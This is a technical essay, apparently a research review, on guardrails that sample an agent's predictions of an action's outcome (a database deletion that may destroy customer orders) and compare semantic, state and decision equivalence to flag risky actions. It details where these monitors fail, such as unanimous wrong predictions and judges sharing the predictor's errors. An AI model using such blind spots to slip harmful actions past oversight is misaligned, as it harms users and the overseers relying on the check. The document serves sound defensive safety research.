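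If the comparison leaves out the orders table, states A and C have the same values, so the ten predictions form clusters of seven and three, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. The guardrail may still flag the deletion, but only because the database refuses it in some predictions. If the database accepted the deletion in every case, all ten predictions would fall into one cluster and the entropy would be zero, even though customers' orders might be lost.

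An action can also have effects outside the database. Suppose changing an order triggers an e-mail to the customer. A prediction that includes the e-mail and one that rules it out leave the tables identical. V therefore needs entries for messages sent, payments made and similar effects that software can't undo. The designer can also add a variable in which the model describes any other effects in ordinary sentences, and the judge compares these descriptions by entailment. This brings back the problem of optional details, but only for effects that no other variable covers.

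Adding variables also makes it less likely that two predictions will match on all of them. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the next position in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets at the same time. Given every player's orders, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 97.7 out of 100 when its predicted pieces were matched individually with the real ones, but it got the whole board right only 65.1 per cent of the time. The same problem arises when a guardrail compares two sampled predictions with each other. If they agree on each of 30 variables with a probability of 0.97, independently, they match on all 30 only about 40 per cent of the time. A long list of variables can therefore make a model look unsure of everything, much as optional details do under entailment.

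Scoring the pieces individually has the opposite weakness. A prediction that nothing on the board would change got only 1.7 per cent of boards entirely right, but it scored 81.5 because most pieces stay where they are. Nearly all of a shop's database is also the same in states A, B and C. The designer should therefore compare the model's lists of predicted changes, so that the unchanged parts can't make different outcomes look alike.

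Other people can change the environment as well. When Ni and colleagues withheld the other players' orders, the share of boards that Qwen3-8B predicted correctly fell from 65.1 to 20.8 per cent. Likewise, a shop's customers keep placing orders while the agent works. Predictions of how many orders the table will hold in an hour may therefore vary because the model can't foresee sales, even if it understands the deletion. Defining each variable as the difference the action makes, compared with leaving the environment alone, removes most of this variation.

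Predictions can differ in values that don't matter in practice. If an action creates an order, one prediction might give it the number 10482 and another 10483, or put its creation one second later. Exact comparison would place these predictions in separate clusters. To avoid this, the designer can drop the time and replace the order number with a placeholder such as "new order 1". Such placeholders are safe only for identifiers that the action itself creates. If the number identifies an existing customer whose card the shop will charge, a placeholder would hide the fact that the predictions charge different people.

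A more flexible solution is to test whether a value meets a condition. He and colleagues needed this for BigCodeBench, whose programming tasks have side effects, random operations and often several acceptable outputs, which made requiring identical signatures too strict. They grouped programs by which conditions in the task description they satisfied. The AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.84 for the same model on competition problems with exact matching. For a new order, suitable conditions would be that its number is unused and its creation time falls within the next minute. The designer has to write such conditions for every kind of action.

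### Vague predictions and identical replies

Many predictions don't give a value for every variable. "The old sessions go" fits both state A and state C, because it doesn't mention the orders. Suppose four of ten predictions contain only this statement, four describe state A in full, and two describe state C. The entropy then depends on how the designer treats variables that a prediction leaves out.

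- If silence counts as "unchanged", the four vague predictions join state A. The clusters contain eight and two predictions, and the entropy is 0.72 bits.
- If silence counts as a value of its own, there are clusters of four, four and two, and the entropy is 1.52 bits.
- If silence matches any value, the vague predictions fit both A and C, although A and C don't fit each other. Equivalence is no longer transitive, and the entropy again depends on the order in which the program reads the samples.

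Treating whatever a prediction doesn't mention as unchanged follows ordinary usage, since people rarely list everything an action leaves alone. It is also the most dangerous choice for a guardrail, because a model that doesn't mention the orders may never have considered them.

Asking for structured predictions avoids much of this. The model fills in a form that lists the variables, entering either a new value, "unchanged" or "unknown" for each one. An ordinary program can then compare the forms exactly. An "unknown" also identifies a fact the guardrail can look up before the action runs. However, the form doesn't ensure that the answers are true, and a model may write "unchanged" by default in all ten samples. Entailment may also fail as a fallback, because an entailment model trained on sentences may sort these forms as badly as it sorted programs, though Bouchard and colleagues did not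 test this.

Another difficulty is that different states can produce the same observation. Li and colleagues distinguish the environment's state, which is mostly hidden, from the observation the agent receives after acting, and their world model predicts the observation. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) also trains models to predict observations, and notes that what it calls "states" are technically observations. During training, a prediction earns a reward if its embedding is close enough to that of the real observation. This training improved the agents' task performance by 19.6 percentage points in a simulated household and 6.9 in customer service.

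A guardrail that compares predicted observations can miss damage that the observations don't report. After the shop's deletion, the database may return only a message that it deleted about 4,000 sessions, whether or not it also deleted the linked orders. Ten predictions of that message would agree, and could all be correct, even if the model couldn't reliably predict whether the orders would survive. The guardrail therefore has to compare predictions of what the tables will contain.

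### Measuring how far apart the clusters are

Even with well-chosen variables, entropy treats every pair of different states as equally different. An even split between two states gives 1 bit whether they differ on one variable out of 30 or on all of them. He and colleagues remedy this for programs by measuring the distance between clusters. The distance d between clusters i and j is the share of test inputs on which their outputs differ, with somewhat smaller penalties when both programs crash. Their first score adds up the distances over all pairs of clusters:

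SDE = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here p is a cluster's share of the samples. A variant, DSDE, sums only the distances between the cluster containing the model's top-ranked program and each other cluster, multiplying each distance by the other cluster's share. DSDE suits a guardrail that bases its verdict on one prediction and uses the remaining samples to check it.

For outcome predictions, the distance could be the share of variables on which two states differ. In the shop, state A differs from B on the sessions table and from C on the orders table, so both distances are 0.5. States B and C differ on both tables, so their distance is 1. SDE is then 0.075 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.185. If the guardrail relies on a prediction of state A, DSDE is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.25.

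On competition problems in Python, DSDE had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 across four models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Semantic entropy with a language model as judge had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69, and a score based on incoherence had 0.53 to 0.69. DSDE took about 5.7 seconds per problem, compared with 13 and 27 for the other two methods. With only three programs and three inputs, its AUROC was still 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini.

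He and colleagues conclude that the size of a disagreement carries information that yes-or-no comparisons lose. The incoherence score supports this conclusion, because it also involves running the programs but doesn't account for how often they differ. Functional entropy is evidence against it, because it also leaves out distance, yet for GPT-4o-mini Bouchard and colleagues reported 0.86 on problems from the same benchmark, slightly above DSDE's 0.84. The two teams sampled at different temperatures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that good behavioural clusters may provide much of the benefit without distances.

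Measuring the distance between states does help when there are many variables. An even split over one variable in 30 gives an SDE of only 0.008, compared with 0.25 for a split over all 30, so a stray difference no longer makes a prediction look doubtful. But counting the variables that differ gives the loss of every linked order in the orders table the same weight as an extra line in a log file. To correct this, the designer has to specify how much each difference matters.

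## Same decision: grouping predictions that call for the same go or no-go

A guardrail predicts an action's outcome to decide whether to let the action run. If two predictions lead to the same verdict, the guardrail will do the same thing whichever one comes true, so their disagreement is no reason to hesitate. This is the argument for decision equivalence, which counts such predictions as the same. Designers can also tell whether a difference between two states matters by checking whether it changes the verdict.

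Two predictions y and y′ belong to the same cluster if d(y) = d(y′), where d(y) is the decision rule's verdict on y. The shop's rule is to block any loss outside the sessions table. Predictions 1 to 8 get a go because they describe no such loss; in 6 to 8, the database rejects the whole deletion. Predictions 9 and 10 get a no-go because they include the loss of orders. Clusters of eight and two have an entropy of 0.72 bits, compared with 1.49 bits for state equivalence and 2.52 bits for bidirectional entailment.

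Decision equivalence removes the doubt about whether the database will carry out the deletion or refuse it. This doubt is harmless for the guardrail, because a refused statement changes nothing. Suppose predictions 9 and 10 had also described a refusal. The state clusters would then contain five predictions each, with an entropy of 1 bit, and the guardrail would probably interrupt a person who had no reason to object. Under decision equivalence, the entropy would be zero. Doubt about optional details is removed in the same way. A model that is certain about a deletion but mentions three side effects at random had 3 bits of entropy under entailment, but has none under decision equivalence unless a side effect changes the verdict.

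With only two verdicts, the entropy depends on a single number, the share q of samples that get a no-go:

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

When predictions are grouped only as go or no-go, the entropy can't exceed 1 bit, and with ten samples it can take only six values: 0, 0.47, 0.72, 0.88, 0.97 and 1. A designer who switches from another criterion therefore has to reset the threshold, since a guardrail with a threshold of 1.2 bits would never raise an alarm. The entropy is also the same for two no-gos in ten as for eight, so the guardrail has to use the majority verdict as well as the entropy.

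### Outcomes that nobody has reason to tell apart

The philosopher John Broome defended a related principle in *Weighing Goods* (1991), that two outcomes count as different only if something about them could make it rational to prefer one to the other. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) illustrates the problem behind this principle with the example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. His preferences are circular, although rational preferences are supposed to be transitive.

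Maurice can escape the charge of irrationality by splitting one outcome in two. Staying home after an offer of Rome becomes his favourite, and staying home after an offer of mountaineering becomes his least favourite, with Rome and mountaineering in between, so his preferences no longer form a circle. The "emptiness problem" is that if people may split outcomes whenever they like, they can explain away any circle, and transitivity no longer rules anything out. Broome's principle allows the split only if the two ways of staying home differ in something that could justify a preference, for instance if turning down a climb would be cowardly.

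Mamou disagrees with Broome about what the example proves. He argues that standard decision theory assumes a description of the choice that already includes everything relevant to the person choosing. On either view, someone has to decide which differences are relevant before applying the theory to a case. Semantic entropy has its own emptiness problem when any optional remark creates a new cluster.

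Broome's principle alone doesn't justify decision equivalence, however. The shop's owner has a good reason to prefer state A, in which the old sessions are deleted, to state B, in which the database rejects the deletion and the job remains undone. By Broome's principle these are different outcomes, yet they get the same verdict. To merge them, the designer must also assume that the prediction is used only for this decision.

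### Finding the right response without finding the exact truth

Research on choosing informative tests often starts from that premise. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) studies how to identify the true hypothesis with as few expensive tests as possible. It divides the hypotheses into classes and requires the tests to identify only the right class. In the paper's application, each class contains versions of one hypothesis that differ only in which test results are wrong, and nobody needs to know which errors occurred. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) treats such classes as a special case of decision regions, each of which contains all the hypotheses for which a particular decision, such as a medical treatment, would succeed.

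Golovin and colleagues show how many tests grouping by decision can save. Suppose there are n equally likely hypotheses, all but the last belong to the same class, and each test checks for one hypothesis. Testing for the last hypothesis settles the class immediately. A method that picks tests to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible doesn't favor that test, and it may need about n/2 tests on average. For a guardrail, the hypotheses are possible outcomes and the tests are look-ups that change nothing. If one of 100 possible outcomes is harmful, the guardrail should check for that one first.

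In the shop, the guardrail could look up how the foreign key is configured. If deleting a session never deletes the linked orders, state C is impossible and the deletion gets a go. The guardrail still can't predict whether the database will carry out the deletion or refuse it, but the decision is the same either way.

Entropy over the verdicts is a poor guide to which fact to look up, though. Golovin and colleagues prove that always choosing the test with the largest expected reduction in class entropy can use on the order of n/log n times the resources of the best strategy. This happens because some tests are informative only in combination, so each looks useless alone. Their algorithm links every two hypotheses in different classes and weights each link by the product of their probabilities. It then picks the test expected to remove the most weight relative to the resources it uses.

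In the shop, the link between A and C has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the link between B and C has a weight of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A and B have no link, because telling them apart wouldn't help. The algorithm's expected cost is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the lowest possible, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For the shop's three states, the factor is about 4.2.

### Outcomes that suit more than one response

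So far each outcome has called for exactly one response. Javdani and colleagues drop this assumption, because several movements of a robot's hand may succeed for the same position of an object, and a viewer may be equally happy with any of several films. Their decision regions can therefore overlap, and testing can stop as soon as one region contains every hypothesis that is still possible.

A designer might count two outcomes as the same if some response suits both, but this relation is not transitive. In state A, only a go is right, since blocking the deletion would stop useful work. In state C, only a no-go is right. In state B, either response works, because the data survive whether the guardrail blocks the statement or the database refuses it. State A therefore matches B, and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. As a result, the greedy algorithm can group the same ten predictions in three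 different ways depending on their order, assuming it compares each prediction with the oldest cluster first.

| State described in the first prediction | Clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A with B; C alone | 0.72 bits |
| B | All together | 0 bits |
| C | C with B; A alone | 1 bit |

Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, states that a relation sorts texts into separate clusters only if every text is equivalent to itself, equivalence runs in both directions, and it is transitive. Within these limits, designers can define equivalence to suit their purpose. One of Liu's examples counts two answers as the same if a language model gives them the same score. Decision equivalence has the same form. Grouping outcomes by any rule that assigns each outcome exactly one value meets all three conditions.

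Javdani and colleagues separate the groups again by combining hypotheses only if they belong to exactly the same regions. In the shop this gives three groups, because A permits only a go, C only a no-go, and B both. Their algorithm can work with these groups because it checks whether one region covers every remaining possibility, instead of using entropy, so doubt between A and B doesn't prolong the search. But semantic entropy over the three groups would be 1.49 bits, the same as under state equivalence.

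A fixed rule with one verdict per outcome keeps the clusters coarse, but someone has to choose the verdict when either would be reasonable. The shop's rule marks state B as a go, which produces clusters of eight and two. Another shop might block any statement the database would refuse anyway, to keep its error log clean. The same predictions would then form clusters of five and five, and the entropy would rise from 0.72 bits to 1 bit. Part of the score can therefore reflect an arbitrary choice in the rule rather than the model's uncertainty.

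### When later steps depend on the same prediction

The premise that a prediction serves only one decision is weakest for agents that plan ahead. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out what happens as a model of the environment has to serve more purposes. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Its model consists of the expected reward r for each action in each state and the probabilities of the states that may follow. The agent uses the model to estimate how good a policy is, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. It does so by repeating a calculation called a Bellman update:

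T v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here s is the present state, A is the action the policy chooses, and S′ is the state that follows. The function v gives the current estimate of each state's value, and γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if they produce the same updates for all of them, however much the models differ otherwise. For example, if two possible next states both have a value of 5, a model can predict one in place of the other without changing the update.

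Adding a policy or a function to the set can only reduce the number of models that qualify. If the set includes every policy and every function, only an exact model qualifies. Grimm and colleagues also give a limit on how much freedom remains. In an environment with three states and two actions, the transition probabilities contain 12 free numbers. Requiring the right updates for two policies and two functions that are sufficiently independent leaves at most six. Adding a third independent function leaves none.

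This theorem concerns models of a whole environment rather than sampled predictions, but the same reasoning applies to an agent with several decisions ahead. If k decisions depend on a predicted outcome, two predictions are equivalent only if they lead to the same choice in all k, so there can be up to 2ᵏ clusters. Suppose the shop's agent will next tell the owner that the old sessions have gone. It should send that message in state A but not in state B, so the two states fall into separate clusters and the entropy returns to 1.49 bits. If the later decisions together depend on every variable the designer has chosen, decision equivalence becomes state equivalence.

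The agent can often avoid this by waiting. After the deletion runs, the agent can check what happened, and the guardrail can make new predictions before the agent sends the message. The first prediction then has to support only the decision about the deletion. Waiting doesn't help if the agent commits to several steps at once, for instance by running a script, or if the first action rules out a safe choice later. In those cases, the rule for the first action has to cover the later consequences too.

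### Training models to predict what a decision needs

Grimm and colleagues also prove that when a model is too limited to represent the environment exactly, the version that best fits the observed transitions may give wrong updates, even if another version within the same limits would give exactly the right ones. Training the predictor to predict everything can therefore make it worse at predicting what the agent needs.

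*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on language-model agents. The usual method trains a model to predict the next observation. The paper's alternative, agent-authored world modelling, uses four steps to build the training text around the agent's needs.

1. In each situation, the agent writes down three things it believes about how the environment works and three open questions whose answers could change its next action.
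2. For each of these statements, a search program retrieves relevant records of actions and their results from other runs.
3. A larger language model receives the statements, the retrieved records and the results of four actions tried in the present situation. It writes a short text that corrects mistaken beliefs and answers the questions as far as the evidence allows.
4. The agent's model trains on these texts before it learns the task itself.

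The researchers tested two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). After reinforcement learning, the smaller model completed 83.1 per cent of the household tasks, compared with 76.8 per cent after training on next observations and 74.0 per cent with no world-model training. The corresponding figures for shopping were 73.4, 67.2 and 59.4 per cent. The larger model's results followed the same order, with smaller gaps.

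Comparisons made before reinforcement learning help to explain the gain. The table gives the smaller model's success rates in per cent.

| Training text | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Next observation | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Task-relevant change of state (one run only) | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| Lessons written from the same evidence, without the agent's statements | 20.8 | 6.2 |
| Agent-authored | 24.7 | 10.7 |

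Describing only the relevant change of state worked better than reproducing the whole observation, but worse than texts written around the agent's questions. Much of the benefit of those texts came from the extra evidence from other runs. Lessons written from that evidence alone achieved 8.8 of the 12.7 points gained over no world-model training on the household tasks, but only 2.0 of 6.5 points on shopping. More of the gain on shopping may therefore be due to the agent's questions.

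The results support choosing what to predict based on what the agent has to decide. They don't test decision equivalence as a way to group predictions, since Cai and colleagues measured completed tasks rather than harmful actions and didn't calculate semantic entropy over predicted outcomes. The questions could still help a designer choose variables for a guardrail. For example, a question about what will happen to linked orders identifies a variable worth checking, although an agent without information about foreign keys won't generate that question.

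*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to a guardrail, because it uses confidence in a predicted outcome to decide whether to run a program. Its agents write machine-learning programs, which are slow to test because each run trains a model. MLE-World is a 4-billion-parameter language model trained on 497,056 logged runs. It reads a program and a description of its data, names one of 82 outcome categories (a clean run or a type of error), and then predicts what the program would print, including error messages and scores. The agent uses the category to choose its next step, improving a program that should run cleanly and debugging one that should fail.

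On 1,700 new programs for tasks it had trained on, MLE-World predicted the right category 86.4 per cent of the time and the right output 77.9 per cent of the time. The best of the larger models that worked from a prompt alone reached 57.2 and 41.1 per cent on the same two measures. On three tasks MLE-World had not trained on, its output match rate fell to 53.3 per cent.

The confidence score is the probability of the most likely category. If it falls below a threshold, the system runs the program instead of trusting the prediction. Ko and colleagues set separate thresholds for predicted successes and failures, based on how long a run would take. The threshold is 0.50 for predicted successes, because a successful program takes a long time to finish. It is 0.56 or 0.83 for predicted failures, depending on the search method, because a failing program usually crashes within seconds. This check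 saved 30 to 40 per cent of the time spent on real runs. The average quality of the solutions changed by between −0.9 and +4.7 percentile points, and several of these changes were within the margin of error.

Suppose MLE-World gives a 40 per cent chance to one type of error, 35 per cent to another and 25 per cent to a clean run. Its confidence is 0.40, so the system runs the program. If outcomes were grouped by decision, into only "debug" and "improve", confidence in "debug" would be 0.75, and with the lower threshold for failures the system would skip the run. The agent would then have to fix an error without knowing which type it was, so the finer categories make sense here.

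The gate also differs from a guardrail in that MLE-World runs the program to find out the result when a prediction is uncertain, whereas for a guardrail, uncertainty is a reason not to run the action. The experiment is therefore evidence that uncertainty over outcome categories can identify unreliable predictions, but not that it can prevent harm.

### Writing the rule before the prediction

Grouping predictions by decision requires a decision rule. A guardrail that works as a gate already has one, but when predictions serve only as advice, there may be no fixed rule. If the rule changes, for instance after an incident, the guardrail can reclassify stored predictions without drawing new samples, provided they include the information the new rule depends on. A rule can't separate outcomes by a harm its author didn't think of, so errors about that harm may stay hidden inside a cluster.

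Designers sometimes write part of a rule into the judge's instructions. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, studied whether mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion changes how language models answer medical examination questions. To calculate semantic entropy for free-text answers, they told GPT-5-mini to group the answers by clinical meaning. It was to group answers that shared a diagnosis, drug, drug class, mechanism or management plan, whatever their wording or level of detail.

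The instructions combine several criteria, which leaves some cases unclear. They also put different diagnoses in different clusters, so two answers with different diagnoses but the same plan could be merged or split. Merging drugs of the same class is usually reasonable, but not if the patient is allergic to only one of them. Testoni and Calixto acknowledge that the same answers may have several valid groupings, and they consider any reasonable one sufficient. They inspected 50 random clusters to check that the answers within each were similar. This can reveal answers that the judge wrongly merged, but not those it wrongly split. A doctor agreed with GPT-5-mini on 89 per cent of 82 answers, but they were assessing whether the answers were correct, not how to group them.

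Numerical limits create a different problem, because they can make more precise predictions look more uncertain. Suppose the shop also blocks any deletion of more than 4,000 sessions. One model's predictions range from 3,950 to 4,050, with half on each side of the limit, so the entropy is 1 bit. Another model's predictions are far less precise, ranging from 5 to 3,900 sessions, but they all fall below the limit, so the entropy is zero.

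A defender of decision equivalence can accept this result, because only the first model's predictions leave the verdict open. But if the harm grows gradually with the number of rows, a wrong verdict close to the limit matters little, and the alarm isn't very useful unless the guardrail also accounts for how much harm a wrong verdict would do. Designers can avoid some of these cases by placing limits where outcomes differ in kind. "No orders lost" is a better boundary than "no more than 4,000 sessions lost", because a model's predictions are less likely to be split between losing no orders and losing some.

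A rule may also lack the information needed to produce a verdict. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a college that can offer support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the probability of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent. If nobody has stated the cost of unnecessary support, the college can't calculate this threshold, and a probability alone can't justify either choice.

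Language models often overlook such gaps. Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with irrelevant sentences in half of their test cases. When asked for a short answer, six small models correctly identified which costs were missing, or that none were, in only 11 to 43 per cent of cases. Training raised this to between 85 and 99.7 per cent. A judge that doesn't notice the gap will guess, and if its guesses vary, the entropy will rise because the rule is incomplete, not because the outcome is uncertain. Designers can prevent this by giving a no-go to every outcome that the rule doesn't cover. Each outcome then has exactly one verdict, but there will be more interruptions.

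### How far to trust the judge's verdicts

A judge of decisions may need to understand the environment, while a judge of entailment mainly needs to understand the two texts. The judge of decisions may also share the predictor's misconceptions, particularly if the same model does both jobs. Suppose the model wrongly believes that the shop's database keeps a recoverable copy of every deleted order. Predictions 9 and 10 correctly warn that the linked orders will be lost, but the judge reasons that they can be recovered and gives both predictions a go. All ten predictions now have the same verdict, so the entropy is zero even though two of them contained the warning.

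Random mistakes have the opposite effect. If all ten predictions call for a go and the judge independently gets 5 per cent of verdicts wrong, the chance that at least one prediction ends up in the wrong cluster is 40 per cent. Asking the judge three times about each prediction and taking the majority verdict reduces this to about 7 per cent. Liu takes a more general approach for judges that compare texts in pairs. He treats each comparison as partly random, infers the clusters from the pattern of all the comparisons, and proves that the error shrinks as the number of texts grows. Neither method corrects a mistake the judge makes every time.

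Yamin and colleagues provide some evidence on how well models apply a rule. They described 200 cases from 20 public datasets in ordinary prose and asked six models, with between 2 and 12 billion parameters, for a probability and a decision. The costs were fully specified, so each stated probability implied exactly one correct decision. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this to between 5 and 8 per cent for three models, but the other three still made many mistakes.

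Stating the costs also shifted the models' probabilities by about 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what random sampling would explain, although the evidence about the case was the same. These were small models, and the task didn't involve an agent's actions. Yamin and colleagues note that in earlier tests the most capable models were fairly coherent, though imperfect. None of this work measured how often a predictor and a judge make the same mistake about an environment.

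The shift in beliefs is a reason to keep the rule out of the predictor's prompt. If the prompt reveals which outcome would block the action, the model might predict that outcome more or less often, regardless of the evidence. But without the rule, the model may not mention the orders at all. The kind of form suggested for state equivalence can solve both problems, provided that it lists every variable the rule depends on and doesn't reveal which values lead to a no-go. An ordinary program can then apply the rule to the answers in the same way for every prediction, unaffected by beliefs about recoverable orders.

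## Which wrong predictions each criterion can flag

The semantic entropy of the same ten predictions depends on the criterion, although the model's knowledge stays the same. The figures for the shop's deletion are below.

| How the predictions are grouped | Cluster sizes | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every prediction in its own cluster | ten of 1 | 3.32 |
| Bidirectional entailment | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2.52 |
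| State equivalence | 5, 3, 2 | 1.49 |
| Decision equivalence | 8, 2 | 0.72 |

A cluster containing a share p of the predictions adds −p log₂ p bits to the entropy. Under entailment, the four clusters of two add 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.464 bits each and the two single predictions add 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.332 bits each, for a total of 2.52 bits. Under decision equivalence, the cluster of eight adds 0.26 bits and the cluster of two adds 0.46, for a total of 0.72 bits.

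### Why merging clusters can't raise the entropy

Suppose two clusters with shares a and b merge into one with share a + b. The entropy falls by

a log₂((a + b)/a) + b log₂((a + b)/b)

Merging states A and B into a single "go" cluster lowers the entropy by 0.5 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.3 log₂(0.8/0.3) = 0.34 + 0.42 = 0.76 bits. The entropy must fall because both fractions are greater than 1, which makes both logarithms positive.

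One clustering refines another if each of its clusters lies within a single cluster of the other. The coarser clustering never has higher entropy, because it can be built by merging clusters of the finer one, and merging can't raise entropy. In the shop, the entailment clusters refine the state clusters, which refine the decision clusters.

The amount lost in merging is the doubt that remains inside the merged clusters:

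H(state) = H(decision) + H(state given decision)

The last term is the average entropy of the states within each decision cluster, weighted by each cluster's share of the predictions. The go cluster holds five predictions of state A and three of state B, so its entropy is 0.95 bits. The no-go cluster holds only state C, so its entropy is zero. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 bits. Adding the decision entropy of 0.72 bits gives the state entropy of 1.49 bits, apart from rounding.

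The same calculation for the entailment clusters adds another 1.04 bits. So of the 2.52 bits under entailment, 0.72 come from doubt about the verdict, 0.76 from doubt about the state that doesn't affect the verdict, and 1.04 from variation in the details the model mentioned.

If all three criteria used the same threshold, entailment would flag every action that state equivalence flags, and state equivalence would flag every action that decision equivalence flags. A finer criterion would therefore catch at least as many errors and interrupt at least as often, but it wouldn't necessarily rank actions by risk any better. Suppose the predictions for one action split evenly between states A and C, while those for another are spread evenly over five harmless states. State equivalence gives the first action an entropy of 1 bit and the second 2.32 bits. Decision equivalence gives the first 1 bit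 and the second 0, which reverses the order.

### When the clusterings don't nest

Vague predictions can break the refinement. Suppose all ten predictions are paraphrases of "The old sessions go". They entail each other, so the entropy under entailment is zero. To compare states, a language model has to extract a value for the orders table, which none of the predictions gives. If it fills in "unchanged" for six predictions and "linked orders gone" for four, the state entropy is 0.97 bits, all of it from these filled-in values. Recording "not mentioned" as its own value restores the refinement, because predictions with the same meaning then get the same values.

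The nesting also fails if the decision turns on an effect that the state variables omit. Suppose the shop also blocks any action that sends e-mails to customers, but the designer compares only the two tables. All ten predictions describe state A, and half of them add that customers will get an e-mail while the other half rule it out. The state entropy is zero and the decision entropy is 1 bit. The general form of the identity still holds:

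H(state) + H(decision given state) = H(decision) + H(state given decision)

Both sides equal the joint entropy of state and decision. Here they are 0 + 1 and 1 + 0. The shorter identity applies only when the state determines the decision, so that H(decision given state) is zero. A designer can ensure this by including in the state every variable that the decision rule depends on.

A judge's mistakes can also break the nesting. The entailment model that put almost every computer program into one cluster merged programs that behaved differently, so in practice its clusters were coarser than the behavioural ones.

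### A separate threshold for each criterion

Because the entropy over two verdicts can't exceed 1 bit, a threshold that suits entailment may never flag anything under decision equivalence.

Putting the scores on a common scale doesn't solve this. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false statements by language models, divides semantic entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, so the highest possible score is 1. The shop's scores become 0.76, 0.45 and 0.22, and the decision score still can't exceed 0.30. Dividing each score by the maximum for its own criterion would let the decision score reach 1, but the maximum for state equivalence depends on how many states are possible, which a designer seldom knows.

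The designer can set the thresholds more reliably from past actions whose results are known. For each criterion, the designer picks the threshold that would have interrupted a tolerable share of the harmless actions, say 5 per cent, and checks how many of the harmful ones it would have caught. With ten samples, it may not be possible to hit 5 per cent exactly. The smallest entropy above zero is 0.47 bits, when one prediction differs from the other nine, so every threshold below that has the same effect.

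Lin and colleagues point out that calibration needs data resembling the conditions of use, and that the later steps of an agent's run may not resemble the earlier ones. Such a threshold, if set using an agent's first few actions, may therefore interrupt the agent too often or too rarely by the fortieth action.

### Four cases

The table compares state and decision equivalence on four hypothetical sets of predictions for the shop's deletion. The majority verdict in each set is go. The last column shows whether running the deletion would be right under the shop's rule.

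| Case | Ten predictions | Real outcome | Wrong predictions | State entropy | Decision entropy | Go is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 5 A, 3 B, 2 C | C | 8 | 1.49 | 0.72 | wrong |
| (b) | 5 A, 5 B | B | 5 | 1 | 0 | right |
| (c) | 5 A, 5 B | C | 10 | 1 | 0 | wrong |
| (d) | 10 A | C | 10 | 0 | 0 | wrong |

In case (a), two of the ten predictions include the lost orders, and both entropies are positive. Either criterion can stop the deletion if its threshold is low enough. With a threshold of 0.8 bits for decision equivalence, the deletion would go ahead and the orders would be lost, because the other eight predictions lead to a go decision.

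In case (b), the database rejects the deletion, so half of the predictions are wrong about the resulting state, but the verdict is right. The doubt about the state is therefore harmless, and decision equivalence removes it.

The predictions in case (c) are the same as in (b), but the database actually deletes the linked orders, an outcome that none of the predictions mentions. Decision equivalence does not flag the error. State equivalence gives 1 bit, so the guardrail may stop the deletion, but only because the predictions disagree about whether the database will refuse the statement. A person who looks into that disagreement still has to discover that the linked orders would be deleted.

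No score calculated from the samples alone can separate (b) from (c), because the samples are identical. A better judge, a different formula or a distance between clusters would not change this. A guardrail that relies only on the samples must stop the deletion in both cases or in neither. State equivalence with a threshold below 1 bit stops both, and decision equivalence stops neither. To tell the cases apart, the guardrail needs other information, such as the configuration of the foreign key. It is an empirical question whether cases like (c) are common enough to justify the interruptions in cases like (b).

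Nobody appears to have published an experiment that applies all three criteria to the same predictions of an agent's outcomes. The closest experiments compare entailment with behavioural clustering on computer programs. A direct test would sample predictions before each action, run the action in a disposable environment and record the resulting state. It would also have to grade each criterion on whether it detects wrongly predicted states and, separately, on whether it detects wrong verdicts. Case (b) counts as an error only in the first grading, so the choice of grading could decide which criterion looks better.

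### Errors on which every sample agrees

In case (d), all samples agree on a wrong prediction, so the entropy is zero under any criterion that groups the predictions by what they claim about the deletion's effects.

Entailment may still produce a positive score here, because the ten predictions may mention different details. Predictions 1 to 5 in the running example all describe state A, but entailment sorts them into clusters of two, two and one. If the model gave each of these five predictions twice, the entropy would be 1.52 bits, slightly more than the state entropy in case (a). A guardrail might then block the deletion and save the orders, but only because of differences in wording. It would block the deletion just as readily if state A were the real outcome.

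In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared how well detection methods catch unanimous errors and other errors in question answering. For each wrong answer a model gave at temperature 0, they drew 15 more answers to the same question at temperature 0.5. If all 16 entailed one another, they counted the error as self-consistent. They then tested the methods on each kind of error separately, mixed with an equal number of right answers. They used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions, one on science and one on trivia.

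| Detection method | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
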